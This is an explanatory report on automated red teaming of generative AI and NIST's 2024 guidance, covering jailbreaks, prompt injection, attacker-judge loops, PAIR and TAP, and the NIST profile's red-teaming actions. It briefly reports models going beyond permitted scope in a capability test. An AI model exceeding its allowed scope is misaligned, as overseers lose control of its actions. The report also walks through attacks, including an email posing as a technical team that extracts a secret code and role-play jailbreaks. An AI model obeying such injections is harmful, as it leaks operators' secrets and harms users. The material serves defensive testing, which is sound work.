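# Automated red teaming of generative AI systems and NIST's 2024 guidance

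## Red teaming, attacker models and the parts of an automated test

Red teaming a generative AI system means attacking it on purpose to learn how it fails, so that its developers can fix the fault before a customer or a criminal finds it. Generative AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other content on request. A red team might try to get a chatbot to repeat a stranger's phone number or promise a refund that the company never offered. In automated red teaming, another AI model writes the attacks, and often also reads the results and tries again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named this method in its July 2024 guidance on generative AI.

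*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American war games that set a "blue team" against an enemy "red team". Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular target. The meaning is looser in AI, so *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises, had to begin by asking what each organiser meant by the term and what counted as success. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, distinguishes security red teaming from content red teaming. Security red teaming covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system containing it, such as an attack that leaks a password. Content red teaming looks for output that breaks the model's agreed standards of behaviour, such as a bigoted joke.

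### The model and the system around it

A text-based system is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes what is usually added to the model to make a product. The application's designer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's input. Retrieval software may fetch documents or web pages and add them to the model's input. Other software acts on the output, for example by filling in a web page or running a command. An agent works in a loop, prompting the model, carrying out the action that the output specifies, and feeding the result back into the next prompt.

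An imaginary online shop has an AI support assistant that reads each customer's email, looks up the order and sends a reply. Its system prompt contains the returns policy, some advice on tone and a staff discount code, because employees order through the same email address and the assistant applies their discount. The assistant must never reveal the code.

Testing the bare model would not show whether the shop's code is safe, because the bare model does not contain the code. The model and the system can also fail separately. If the model writes the code into a reply and a filter on outgoing mail deletes it, only the model has failed. Mail software that quotes the assistant's instructions at the foot of every message would leak the code even if the model wrote nothing wrong. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks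 problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings. A developer whose model ends up in thousands of products has reason to test the model alone, because it cannot inspect them all, but the shop has only one product and can test the whole of it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Many attacks on language models work because the model receives the designer's instructions, the user's message and any fetched document as one run of text, with no hard boundary between instructions and information.

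A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help that its rules forbid. Suppose a quiz app forbids its model to give away answers. A player asks the model to play a forgetful quizmaster who reads the answer card aloud, and the model reveals the answers.

Prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a visitor tells a museum's chatbot that the director has changed the rules and every answer must now rhyme. If the chatbot starts to rhyme, the visitor has overridden the museum's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material that the model reads. For example, a baker adds a line to a recipe page, in white text on a white background, asking any AI model that summarises the page to call the cake the best in the world.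 A reader who asks for a summary gets the praise without seeing the line. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the system's own user.

The shop's assistant reads email on the shop's behalf, so a malicious instruction in a customer's email is an indirect injection. If the customer typed the same instruction into a chat window on the shop's website, it would be a direct injection.

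Writers have disagreed about how these terms fit together. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticized an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue for treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both jailbreaks and direct injections under the wider heading of direct prompting attacks. The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection is useful because they need different fixes. Training the recipe reader's model to refuse forbidden requests more firmly would not stop it from praising the cake, since no rule forbids that. The fault there is that the model followed instructions from a web page. A single text can still be both a jailbreak and an injection, as when an attacker hides a jailbreak in a document.

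### From goal to record

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described an early automated set-up at the AI company DeepMind. One language model wrote test prompts, a target model answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged the harmful answers. They cited Tay as a warning. Microsoft released this Twitter bot in 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after several users had provoked it into racist and sexual tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one. Perez and colleagues wrote that paying people to look for such gaps works, but that the expense limits how many failures they find and how varied these are. According to *What is red-teaming?*, in the documentation for the open-source testing tool garak, few people do the work well.

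An attacker model, a target model and a judge remain the core of the method. Vassilev and colleagues note that it needs only query access (the ability to send inputs and read outputs) and that no person has to refine the attacks. A usable test also needs a goal at the start and a record at the end.

The goal defines the failure that the attacker model should try to cause. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) notes that most earlier work specified the target behaviour only as an undesirable response. That is too vague for the shop, where a curt email might then count as a successful attack. The tester also has to decide which inputs the attacker can control. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing services for agents, separates the attack objective (the violation to bring about) from the attack surface (the inputs the attacker can reach) and the payload (the text the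 attacker inserts). The operator of *MUZZLE* (2026), a system for testing agents that browse the web, supplies the agent, an ordinary user task, any logins and the adversarial objectives, ideally in plain language. For the shop, the objective is to make the code reach an outside address. The surface is the subject line and body of an email from an ordinary customer, and the ordinary task is a question about a late parcel.

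The attacker model is a language model instructed or trained to write attacks. OpenAI built the one described in *GPT‑Red* (2026) for this purpose and keeps it separate from the models it releases. Testers must decide how much the attacker model may see. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave theirs the task, the objective and the public description of the target's tools, but withheld the target's private instructions and the judge's answer key. An attacker model that could read the shop's system prompt would already have the code, so its success would be weak evidence that a customer could get it.

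The target model should run inside a close copy of the real system, with the same prompt, tools and filters but invented customers. A dummy code can replace the real one so that a successful attack does no harm.

The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a short script that searches the outgoing mail for the discount code, a classifier, another language model or a person. The judge in *MUZZLE* checks whether the agent adopted the attacker's objective and whether it completed it. If the shop's assistant tries to send the code and the filter stops it, the assistant has adopted the objective but not completed it, and the developers will want to know both facts.

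The last part of an automated test is the record, which goes to the people who can fix the fault. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), each finding includes a title, a risk type, a severity, a suggested remedy and the exact conversation turns that established it. Mao and colleagues also want the record to explain why the attack worked. They argue that most tools leave this out, so if a stored attack later fails, nobody can tell whether the weakness is gone or only that particular text has stopped working. They describe an attack on a coding agent in which six routine edits to a settings file together removed a security check. A record of the principle, that individually harmless edits can together disable a control, remains useful long after those six edits stop working.

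The record goes to whoever can fix the fault. The shop can rewrite its prompt or remove the code from it, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. When outsiders find a weakness, NVIDIA recommends that they tell the model's owner and allow time for a repair, a practice that security researchers call coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### One round at the shop

Mao and colleagues write a single attempt as three short equations. With their notation slightly simplified, attempt number k is

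qₖ = M(x, Dₖ₋₁)  τₖ = Exec(A, qₖ)  yₖ = J(τₖ)

On attempt k, the attacker model M receives the visible facts about the task (x) and the feedback from all earlier attempts (Dₖ₋₁), and produces an attack (qₖ). The target system A runs with that attack in place and produces a trace τₖ of messages, actions and results. The judge J assigns the trace a verdict yₖ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The trace and verdict then become part of the feedback for the next attempt.

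At the shop, the attacker model's first email asks about a late parcel and adds that a friend in the warehouse promised the staff discount as an apology. The assistant replies with the delivery date and says it cannot share staff discounts. The judge finds no code in the reply and returns 0.

The reply still confirms that a staff discount exists and shows that the assistant refuses an open request for one. The attacker model's second email doesn't mention discounts. It poses as a message from the shop's technical team and requests a copy of the assistant's settings, supposedly to trace a fault in the parcel notices. This time the assistant pastes in a block of its instructions, including the code. The judge returns 1, and the record keeps both emails, both replies and a likely explanation: the assistant withholds the code when asked for a discount, but treats a request for its settings as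 routine maintenance. The shop learns more from this explanation than from the winning email alone, and can use it to design further tests, such as asking the assistant to translate its settings.

OpenAI ran a similar test on a real agent that manages a vending machine in its office. GPT‑Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the live machine and met all of its objectives. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the faults and began testing new safeguards.

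### Hard cases

Some products sold as automated red teaming belong to closely related categories. In most cases, a test counts as automated red teaming if a machine produces new attacks in pursuit of a goal and the target is an AI system.

Suppose the shop saves every email that once worked and sends the whole list again after each update. NVIDIA uses garak this way, storing known exploits to try on other models. The routine is sensible, but it isn't automated red teaming because it doesn't look for new attacks. A developer can patch a model against a known list, so a clean result shows only that the old attacks no longer work. Replay can still be a tough test. When Mao and colleagues attacked the coding agent Claude Code, one benchmark's published attacks succeeded in 65% of cases on average. Five rival methods, each reusing what an earlier search had found, succeeded in 48% to 59% of cases,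 and their own method succeeded in 77%.

An attacker model might also write a thousand emails in one batch without receiving any replies. This still counts as automated red teaming because the attacks are new, but it lacks adaptation, which means revising an attack in response to a particular target and its defences.

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores them by the same rules, so that people can compare the results. NIST has drafted separate guidance for such tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, likewise leaves red teaming out of its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), though it grants that some red teaming can be automated. A test is therefore not red teaming just because it is graded automatically. A benchmark depends on repetition, whereas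 a red team looks for something nobody has tried and needs only one failure to prove that the failure is possible. Red teaming can still reuse parts of a benchmark. Mao and colleagues took their scenarios and judges from existing benchmarks, but their exercise was red teaming because an attacker model searched within those scenarios.

A penetration test of the shop's servers, in which hired hackers look for weak passwords and unpatched software, does not count as AI red teaming here, because the model's behaviour plays no part in the break-in. The test may still protect the AI system, since a thief who gets into the servers could copy the model, a danger that CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* says AI testers should take seriously. A test does count if an email gets the assistant to issue a database command that wipes the order history, because the attack goes through the model,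 even though it damages an ordinary database.

Whether a person using a script is doing manual or automated red teaming depends on who invents the attacks. If a tester writes twenty emails, a script sends them and collects the answers, and the tester reads the answers and writes twenty more, the red teaming is manual. Once a model takes over the rewriting, it becomes automated, even if a person still chooses the goals and checks the findings. Some practitioners would resist that label. NVIDIA's account, which draws on interviews with dozens of red teamers, describes the activity as manual, with automation mainly supplying insight to the humans. This may well be an accurate description of how red teamers work, but as a definition it would exclude GPT‑Red, which worked out its own attacks on the vending machine.

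The last related practice, testing whether a model can hack computers, shares most of its vocabulary with red teaming. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute placed agents in practice networks and told them to act as cybersecurity experts, according to OpenAI, one of whose models took part. Such a test measures a capability and does not count as red teaming, because the model is the attacker and not the target. OpenAI has worked with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on both kinds of project, measuring what its models can do in cybersecurity and, separately, red-teaming the security of its ChatGPT Agent product. A hacking test becomes red teaming when the model has rules against hacking and an attacker model tries to talk it into breaking them, which is a search for jailbreaks. The UK evaluation found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, but these surfaced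 in a routine capability test that used no attacker model to look for faults.

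## What NIST's 2024 profile says about red teaming

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) offers businesses official US advice on testing their AI systems. It applies NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, to generative AI. Because the two titles are easy to confuse, this report calls the 2024 document "the NIST profile".

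A NIST profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. Both the framework and the profile are voluntary. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST write a companion to the framework for generative AI. The order also gave NIST a separate task, which NIST described as developing guidelines for AI evaluation and red teaming. Most of the profile covers risk management in general, and its main passage on red teaming fills less than two pages of an appendix.

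NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests sorting them into three groups. The technical faults are confabulation (stating false things with confidence), dangerous or hateful content, harmful bias, leaks of private data, and components from unvetted suppliers. Misuse by people covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, obscene or abusive images, disinformation, computer security breaches, and unhealthy dealings with AI systems, such as trusting them too much. The risks to society at large are environmental damage and intellectual property infringement. Privacy belongs in all three groups. NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in 2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

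The rest of the main text consists of 212 suggested actions, arranged under the framework's four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's context and what might go wrong in it, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. Each action has a code, such as MS-2.7-007 for the seventh action under subcategory 2.7 of Measure, which deals with security. The public working group that helped shape the actions concentrated on governance, testing before release, the disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where text or an image came from). Partly for that reason, far more actions deal with provenance than with red teaming.

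### NIST's definition and its four types

NIST defines AI red-teaming as a structured exercise in which testers probe an AI system for "flaws and vulnerabilities". Its examples of flaws are inaccurate, harmful and discriminatory outputs, and it adds that testers often work in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. Executive Order 14110 had a similar definition, but according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order also specified adversarial methods and mentioned the risks of misuse. NIST's looser definition could include tests that involve no attack, such as asking a shop's AI assistant forty ordinary questions about returns and finding that it misquotes the policy.

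*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines red teaming differently from NIST, as safety and security evaluation by a third party. A test the shop runs on its own assistant would therefore count as red teaming under NIST's definition but not under CISA's. A company that reports having "red-teamed" a product should say who did the testing.

NIST classes red teaming as a form of structured public feedback, alongside focus groups, surveys and field tests. One of its suggested actions, MS-1.1-008, gives red teaming as an example of a structured human feedback exercise. The appendix accordingly advises organisers to obtain informed consent and to pay participants. This is sensible advice for volunteers who may provoke a chatbot into abuse, but it doesn't apply when the attacker is a model. NIST seems to have thought of red teaming mainly as work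 done by people.

The appendix describes four types of red teaming. In the "general public" type, ordinary users draw on their own experience, and NIST notes that large groups can make this more effective. The shop might invite two hundred customers to try to get refunds they don't deserve. In the "expert" type, specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity do the testing. The shop might use a refund fraud investigator. The "combination" type is for when specialists are hard to find. For instance, members of the public write prompts, and a few experts check or correct them.

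In the remaining type, which NIST calls "human / AI", generative AI does the red teaming in combination with people, either specialists or non-specialists. NIST makes only two claims about AI-led red teaming. It can be "more cost effective than human red-teamers alone", and human-led and AI-led exercises may be "better suited for eliciting different types of harms".

Both claims are modest. NIST does not claim that a model could replace a human red team, and it gives no figures for the cost. It also does not say which harms, such as insults or leaked passwords, are better suited to people and which to models. This type of red teaming assumes that people take part, so an attacker model that runs alone fits only if the person who later reads the results counts as part of the team.

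AI-led red teaming appears only in the profile's appendix. None of the 212 actions mentions it, and the reference list omits the DeepMind experiment by Perez and colleagues, which had demonstrated the method two years earlier. Elsewhere, NIST treats automated attacks as a danger, warning under information security that generative AI could make hacking easier by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

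### Actions on what to test and when

Eleven of the actions mention red teaming or red teamers, and a few others describe much the same activity in other terms, such as "adversarial testing". The nine in the table come closest to specifying what a tester should look for or when.

| Action | What NIST suggests | When | Risk tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-4.1-002 | Write policies for measuring risk in the setting where people will use the system, with standard protocols and exercises such as red teaming or independent evaluation | Not stated | Weapons information; value chain |
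| MP-2.3-005 | Plan adversarial tests for vulnerabilities, manipulation and misuse | Regularly | Information security |
| MP-5.1-005 | Look for unforeseen failures through adversarial role-play, red teaming or chaos testing | Not stated | Information security |
| MS-2.6-007 | Check whether people could get round the safety measures | Regularly | Weapons information; information security |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team for use of the system against other systems, for prompt injection, and for older attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning and model extraction | Not stated | Information security; harmful bias; dangerous content |
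| MS-2.8-002 | Keep a record of the instructions that annotators or red teamers received | Not stated | Human-AI configuration |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for leaks of training data, of personal, confidential or copyrighted information, and of people's locations | Not stated | Human-AI configuration; information integrity; intellectual property |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure bias across groups, partly by red teaming with counterfactual and low-context prompts | Not stated | Harmful bias; dangerous content |
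| MS-4.2-001 | Run adversarial tests to map and measure risks, including attempts to fool provenance tools | Regularly | Information integrity; information security |

Chaos testing means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad examples in the data a model learns from. Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries. A counterfactual prompt changes only one detail, such as a customer's gender. A low-context prompt is a bare phrase, such as "leader", that leaves the model to fill in the details. NIST says that not every action applies to every organisation. The shop, for example, does not train its own model, so it could leave poisoning tests to the developer.

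The profile gives more guidance on what to test than on when to test it. Three of the nine actions recommend regular testing, but none gives an interval. Other actions name events that should trigger a new assessment. MG-3.1-003, for instance, recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or after connecting it to a source of retrieved documents. The shop would learn more by following that advice than by testing on the first of every month. If it connects the assistant to a new database of product reviews, strangers can put text in front of the model by writing reviews, and last month's clean test result no longer covers the system customers are using.

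The risk tags are a poor guide to the actions. MS-2.10-001 belongs to the subcategory on privacy and concerns leaks of personal information, yet it lacks the data privacy tag, so a compliance officer searching the tables for that tag would miss it. The tags on the eleven actions that mention red teaming cover only eight of the profile's twelve risks, omitting confabulation, data privacy, environmental impacts and obscene content. The actions are also suggestions, and the appendix concentrates on testing before deployment. The security company Mindgard therefore overstates the guidance when it describes the profile as strongly recommending red teaming before and after deployment across twelve categories of risk.

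### Three attack goals for the shop

An attacker model needs something more specific than a row of this table. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on a public red-teaming exercise, counts the profile among the best-known frameworks. It also discusses the criticism that popular lists of risks are too general for most exercises because every setting has its own norms and values. The shop would have this problem if it told an attacker model to "assess resilience against prompt injection". It has to turn the suggestion into a failure that would matter to its customers.

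For MS-2.7-007, the attacker model's goal could be to change the delivery address on another customer's order. As before, the model controls only a customer's email. A script compares the order records before and after each email and reports a successful attack if the address on another customer's order has changed. If the order software blocks a change that the assistant requested, the script should record that separately.

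A second goal, based on MS-2.10-001, is a reply that reveals another customer's name, address or purchases. The judge has to distinguish leaks from confabulations, because a language model can make up a convincing address and the two faults need different repairs. Testers can make this easier by filling the practice copy with fictional customers whose details appear nowhere else. If a reply contains one of those addresses, the assistant has leaked it, whereas an address that matches no record is probably made up.

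The goal for MS-2.11-002 is to find a complaint that the assistant answers differently depending on who sends it. The attacker model writes a complaint about a broken lamp, and the test software sends it under two names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Suppose one customer gets a refund and the other gets a voucher. Neither reply looks wrong on its own, so the judge has to compare them. A language model can also give different answers to the same email, so the software must send each version many times before anyone can attribute the difference to the name.

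NIST supplied the subject of each goal, and the shop had to decide what the attacker may access or change and what counts as success. It still has to decide how many emails to send and how many failures to accept.

### What NIST left open

The profile contains no advice on building an attacker model, so testers must choose the model, write its instructions and decide whether it should see the target's earlier replies. NIST recommends a purpose-built testing environment, such as its Dioptra software, but testers must still supply the attacker.

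NIST also does not suggest a query budget, the number of times an attacker may try an input on the target. A company can say that it has followed MS-2.7-007 whether it sends its chatbot twenty hand-written emails or uses an attacker model that sends twenty thousand and revises them after every refusal. The two results would mean very different things, but the action does not require the company to disclose how many emails it sent.

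NIST also does not say whether a person, a script or another model should decide if an attack has worked, though it asks organisations to estimate the errors in their measurements. It does call for minimum thresholds that feed into the decision to release a system (GV-1.3-002), but leaves each organisation to set them according to its own tolerance for risk.

Before NIST finished the profile, the computer scientist Hoda Heidari proposed a fuller checklist of what red-teaming guidelines should require, at a Carnegie Mellon University workshop in February 2024. Before an exercise, organisers would specify whether they were testing a model or a whole system, what kind of attacker they had in mind, what weakness they were looking for and how they would recognise success. During it, they would settle the testers' time, computing power, access to the model, permitted methods and any AI tools. Afterwards,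 they would decide who could read and verify the findings, and whether the exercise had met its own criteria. Elham Tabassi, one of the profile's eight authors, spoke about NIST's duties at the same workshop.

Parts of Heidari's list have counterparts in the profile, including the make-up of the team and the record of its instructions. But none of the profile's actions specifies what access, computing power or AI tools a red team should have. These are the details that matter most when the attacker is a model, because they determine how strong an attack it can carry out.

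NIST had good reason to leave some of this open. The profile is for every kind of organisation, and no single pass mark would suit both a florist and a hospital. Any particular attacker model that NIST had recommended in 2024 would also be weak by today's standards. NIST had less reason to leave out query budgets. It could have asked testers to report how many attempts they made and what the attacker could see, without prescribing either, so that readers could compare results across companies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which NIST links to on the same page as its remarks on AI-led red teaming, asks whether the practice is concrete enough to support regulation or is only a vague idea that attracts broad support. Judging by the profile, regulators would have had to add a good deal of detail before they could enforce a red-teaming requirement.

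In the profile's appendix, NIST warns that current methods for testing before release may be inadequate or a poor match for real use, and that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess whether a system is reliable. A later NIST pilot, ARIA 0.1, tried to narrow the gap between laboratory and real use. It combined model testing, red teaming and field testing of the kind the profile describes (NIST, 2025). Expert annotators and human testers supplied the judgements, so the pilot is an example of human judging and does not cover automated judges.

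### The profile's standing in December 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, a second order told officials to review everything agencies had done under the first, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. That review covered the profile. The rescission ended the instruction to write such a document, but NIST had finished it six months earlier. Because the profile is voluntary, it imposed no duties for the rescission to remove.

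A more direct threat to the text came in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes that month's AI Action Plan as a call to remove onerous regulations. Under the plan, NIST was also to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction did not mention the profile, but applying it there would require deeper cuts, because information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts are three of the profile's twelve risks. Among the red-teaming actions, the bias tests in MS-2.11-002 would be the most likely to be removed, while the tests for prompt injection and leaked information would probably remain.

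NIST does not appear to have revised, renumbered or withdrawn the profile. In August 2026, its catalogue entry for the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), still had the original title, date and identifier. NIST's more recent news announcements include several new drafts, but no new edition of the profile and no notice that NIST has renumbered or withdrawn it. A copy marked "Withdrawn Draft" may turn up in a search, but this is the April 2024 draft, which NIST withdrew on 26 July 2024 because the final version had replaced it.

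Organisations also continue to use the profile. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (March 2026), part of a private catalogue of security controls, matches those controls to the profile's suggested actions. A company that already follows the catalogue can use the mapping to see which actions it has covered.

The institutions around the profile have changed more than its text. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and NIST now abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI. The AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, with a wider remit that includes promoting American AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Neither new name includes the word "safety", although much of the consortium's work still concerns testing and measurement.

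The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds tasks similar to those in Executive Order 14110 in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. One was a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models to the government. NIST was among the agencies responsible, and the deadline was 1 August. Disclosing a model is different from red teaming it, and the new order did not restore the profile's old legal basis.

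### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

NIST's newest papers refer to "SI systems" where the profile has "AI systems". The change follows the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The order defines the term as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence.

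The new name therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Most AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond that of any human, but in a NIST paper the shop's email assistant is also an SI system. The definition may change again, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

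NIST says on its website that it is updating its communications to comply, but the work is incomplete. The same page gives a contact address for the "AI RMF Team" and has an item on "Using AI to Enhance Productivity" that then describes the uses of SI. Anyone searching NIST's publications for guidance on red teaming should try both "AI" and "SI".

### The newer taxonomies of attacks

The profile briefly explains a few attacks. Under dangerous content, it describes jailbreaking as manipulating prompts to get around controls on output. It puts prompt injection under information security and notes that researchers had already used indirect injection to steal data and run malicious code. It gives agents almost no attention, and the phrase "autonomous agents" occurs only once among the 212 actions, in a list of security threats. That is a serious gap for a business like the shop, whose assistant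 reads strangers' emails and acts on them.

For more detail, the profile refers readers to the edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* that was current in 2024. A new edition followed in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, with co-authors from Northeastern University, the UK's AI Security Institute and the voice-software company ElevenLabs. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

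The draft is numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, whereas earlier editions were in the AI 100-2 series, which the announcement calls "historical". Other new drafts have also moved to SP 2400 numbers. A paper on evaluating how much AI increases people's abilities is SP 2400-801, while related papers from earlier in the year had numbers beginning AI 800. A future edition of the profile may well get an SP 2400 number too, but for now it remains AI 600-1.

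NIST (2026) says in its bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them. The draft sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also has a new index of attacks on agents, so that people can refer to a particular attack precisely.

This would help the shop with the part of its test that the profile describes least precisely. MS-2.7-007 gives one example of an attack on generative AI, "prompt injection". With a finer classification, the shop could record which kinds of injection its attacker model had tried and notice any it had missed. It could also state what the assumed attacker knows. A former employee who remembers the system prompt is a stronger opponent than a customer who has seen only the assistant's replies, so a test against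 the customer would reveal little about how the assistant would fare against the employee.

Vassilev and colleagues present their terms as groundwork for other standards and for future practice guides. Their classification of attacks does not specify how many emails the shop should send or how many leaks it should tolerate, so any official advice on those numbers will probably have to come from the guides.

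## Attacker models that search by prompting

The simplest attacker model is an ordinary language model that is instructed to attack, with no retraining. The tester writes a system prompt that states the goal, describes some kinds of attack and sets the format of the answer. The model then writes the attack prompts.

In one-shot generation, the attacker model writes a batch of attacks without seeing any replies. DeepMind's 2022 experiment started this way. If the shop's assistant refuses every open request for a discount, most of a batch may fail for the same reason. Search methods avoid this waste by using the target's replies.

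### Refining one attack: PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, turned this idea into an algorithm called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The tester supplies an objective and a maximum number of rounds, K. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model reads the objective and the record of its earlier attempts, and writes a new prompt.
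2. The target model receives that prompt alone, with no memory of the earlier ones, and answers it.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer, and gives a score of 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 1, the program returns the prompt and stops. After a 0, it adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's record and starts the next round.

Before each new attempt, the attacker model must also write a short assessment of how to improve on the last one. When Chao and colleagues removed this requirement, success against the open model Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. Removing the example attacks from the attacker's system prompt had a larger effect, reducing success to 76%.

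PAIR runs several of these searches, or streams, in parallel. N streams of K rounds each send at most N × K queries, so the standard setting of 30 streams and three rounds allows up to 90. The streams use three system prompts, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role play worked best by a wide margin.

On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2 and 3% and 0% against two early Claude models, which had more extensive safety training. A successful attack on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average. Against Vicuna, a search took about half a minute and cost three cents.

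The most capable model is not always the best attacker. With Vicuna as the target, GPT-3.5 succeeded as the attacker on 69% of the requests, Vicuna itself on 78%, and the open model Mixtral on 88%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered with its attacks and that the open models were easier to hold to the required format.

### Branching and pruning: TAP

A PAIR stream makes one revision at a time, so a bad revision uses up a whole round. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) in *Tree of Attacks*. In TAP, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, and the method drops the weak ones.

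Suppose the shop's assistant has just refused an email asking for the discount. The attacker model writes four revisions. One poses as the technical team, one claims to come from a new employee, one offers to check the code for typing errors, and one goes off topic and asks about opening hours. A second model, the evaluator, deletes the last email because even a full answer would not reveal the code. The other three go to the assistant. The evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 means success. If no reply scores 10, each surviving email becomes the starting point for four more.

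The tester sets three numbers: the branching factor b (revisions per prompt), the width w (prompts kept after each round) and the depth d (maximum number of rounds). In the notation of *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), slightly simplified, one round turns the current set of prompts Sₜ into the next set:

Cₜ₊₁ = the b revisions of every prompt in Sₜ  
Vₜ₊₁ = the prompts in Cₜ₊₁ that are still on topic  
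Sₜ₊₁ = the w prompts in Vₜ₊₁ whose replies score highest

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP with a branching factor of b = 4, a maximum width of w = 10 and a maximum depth of d = 10. The first round can produce 4 prompts, the second 16, and each of the remaining eight 40, for a maximum of 340. Most searches stop far earlier. PAIR is the special case of TAP with b = 1 and no pruning.

They compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

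| Target model | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries | TAP success | TAP mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

TAP did better on all five, although it used twice as many queries on Claude 3 Opus. To separate the effects of branching and pruning, Mehrotra and colleagues removed each in turn and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times for each request. When they stopped deleting off-topic prompts, success fell to 72%, because these prompts can fill all ten places and push out the useful ones, and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4.

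The target models in these tests are now obsolete, but many current methods still use the two designs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls PAIR a general template for red teaming, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, which varies the identity behind each attack, builds on TAP.

### Sequential and independent queries

A tester with 90 queries can make 90 separate attempts, revise one attack 90 times, or do something in between. Chao and colleagues favoured many short searches. They found most jailbreaks on the first or second query of a search, and gains shrank as searches grew longer. In searches of more than 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

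OpenAI tested the choice more directly in its paper on GPT-Red. The attacker in this experiment was a frozen model, whose weights did not change during the test, rather than GPT-Red itself. It was also "helpful-only", meaning it was trained to follow requests without the usual refusals. The target was a GPT-5 series model, and each task gave it a high-priority instruction, such as a rule in the system prompt. The attacker could fill in one lower-priority message, and won if the target then broke the instruction.

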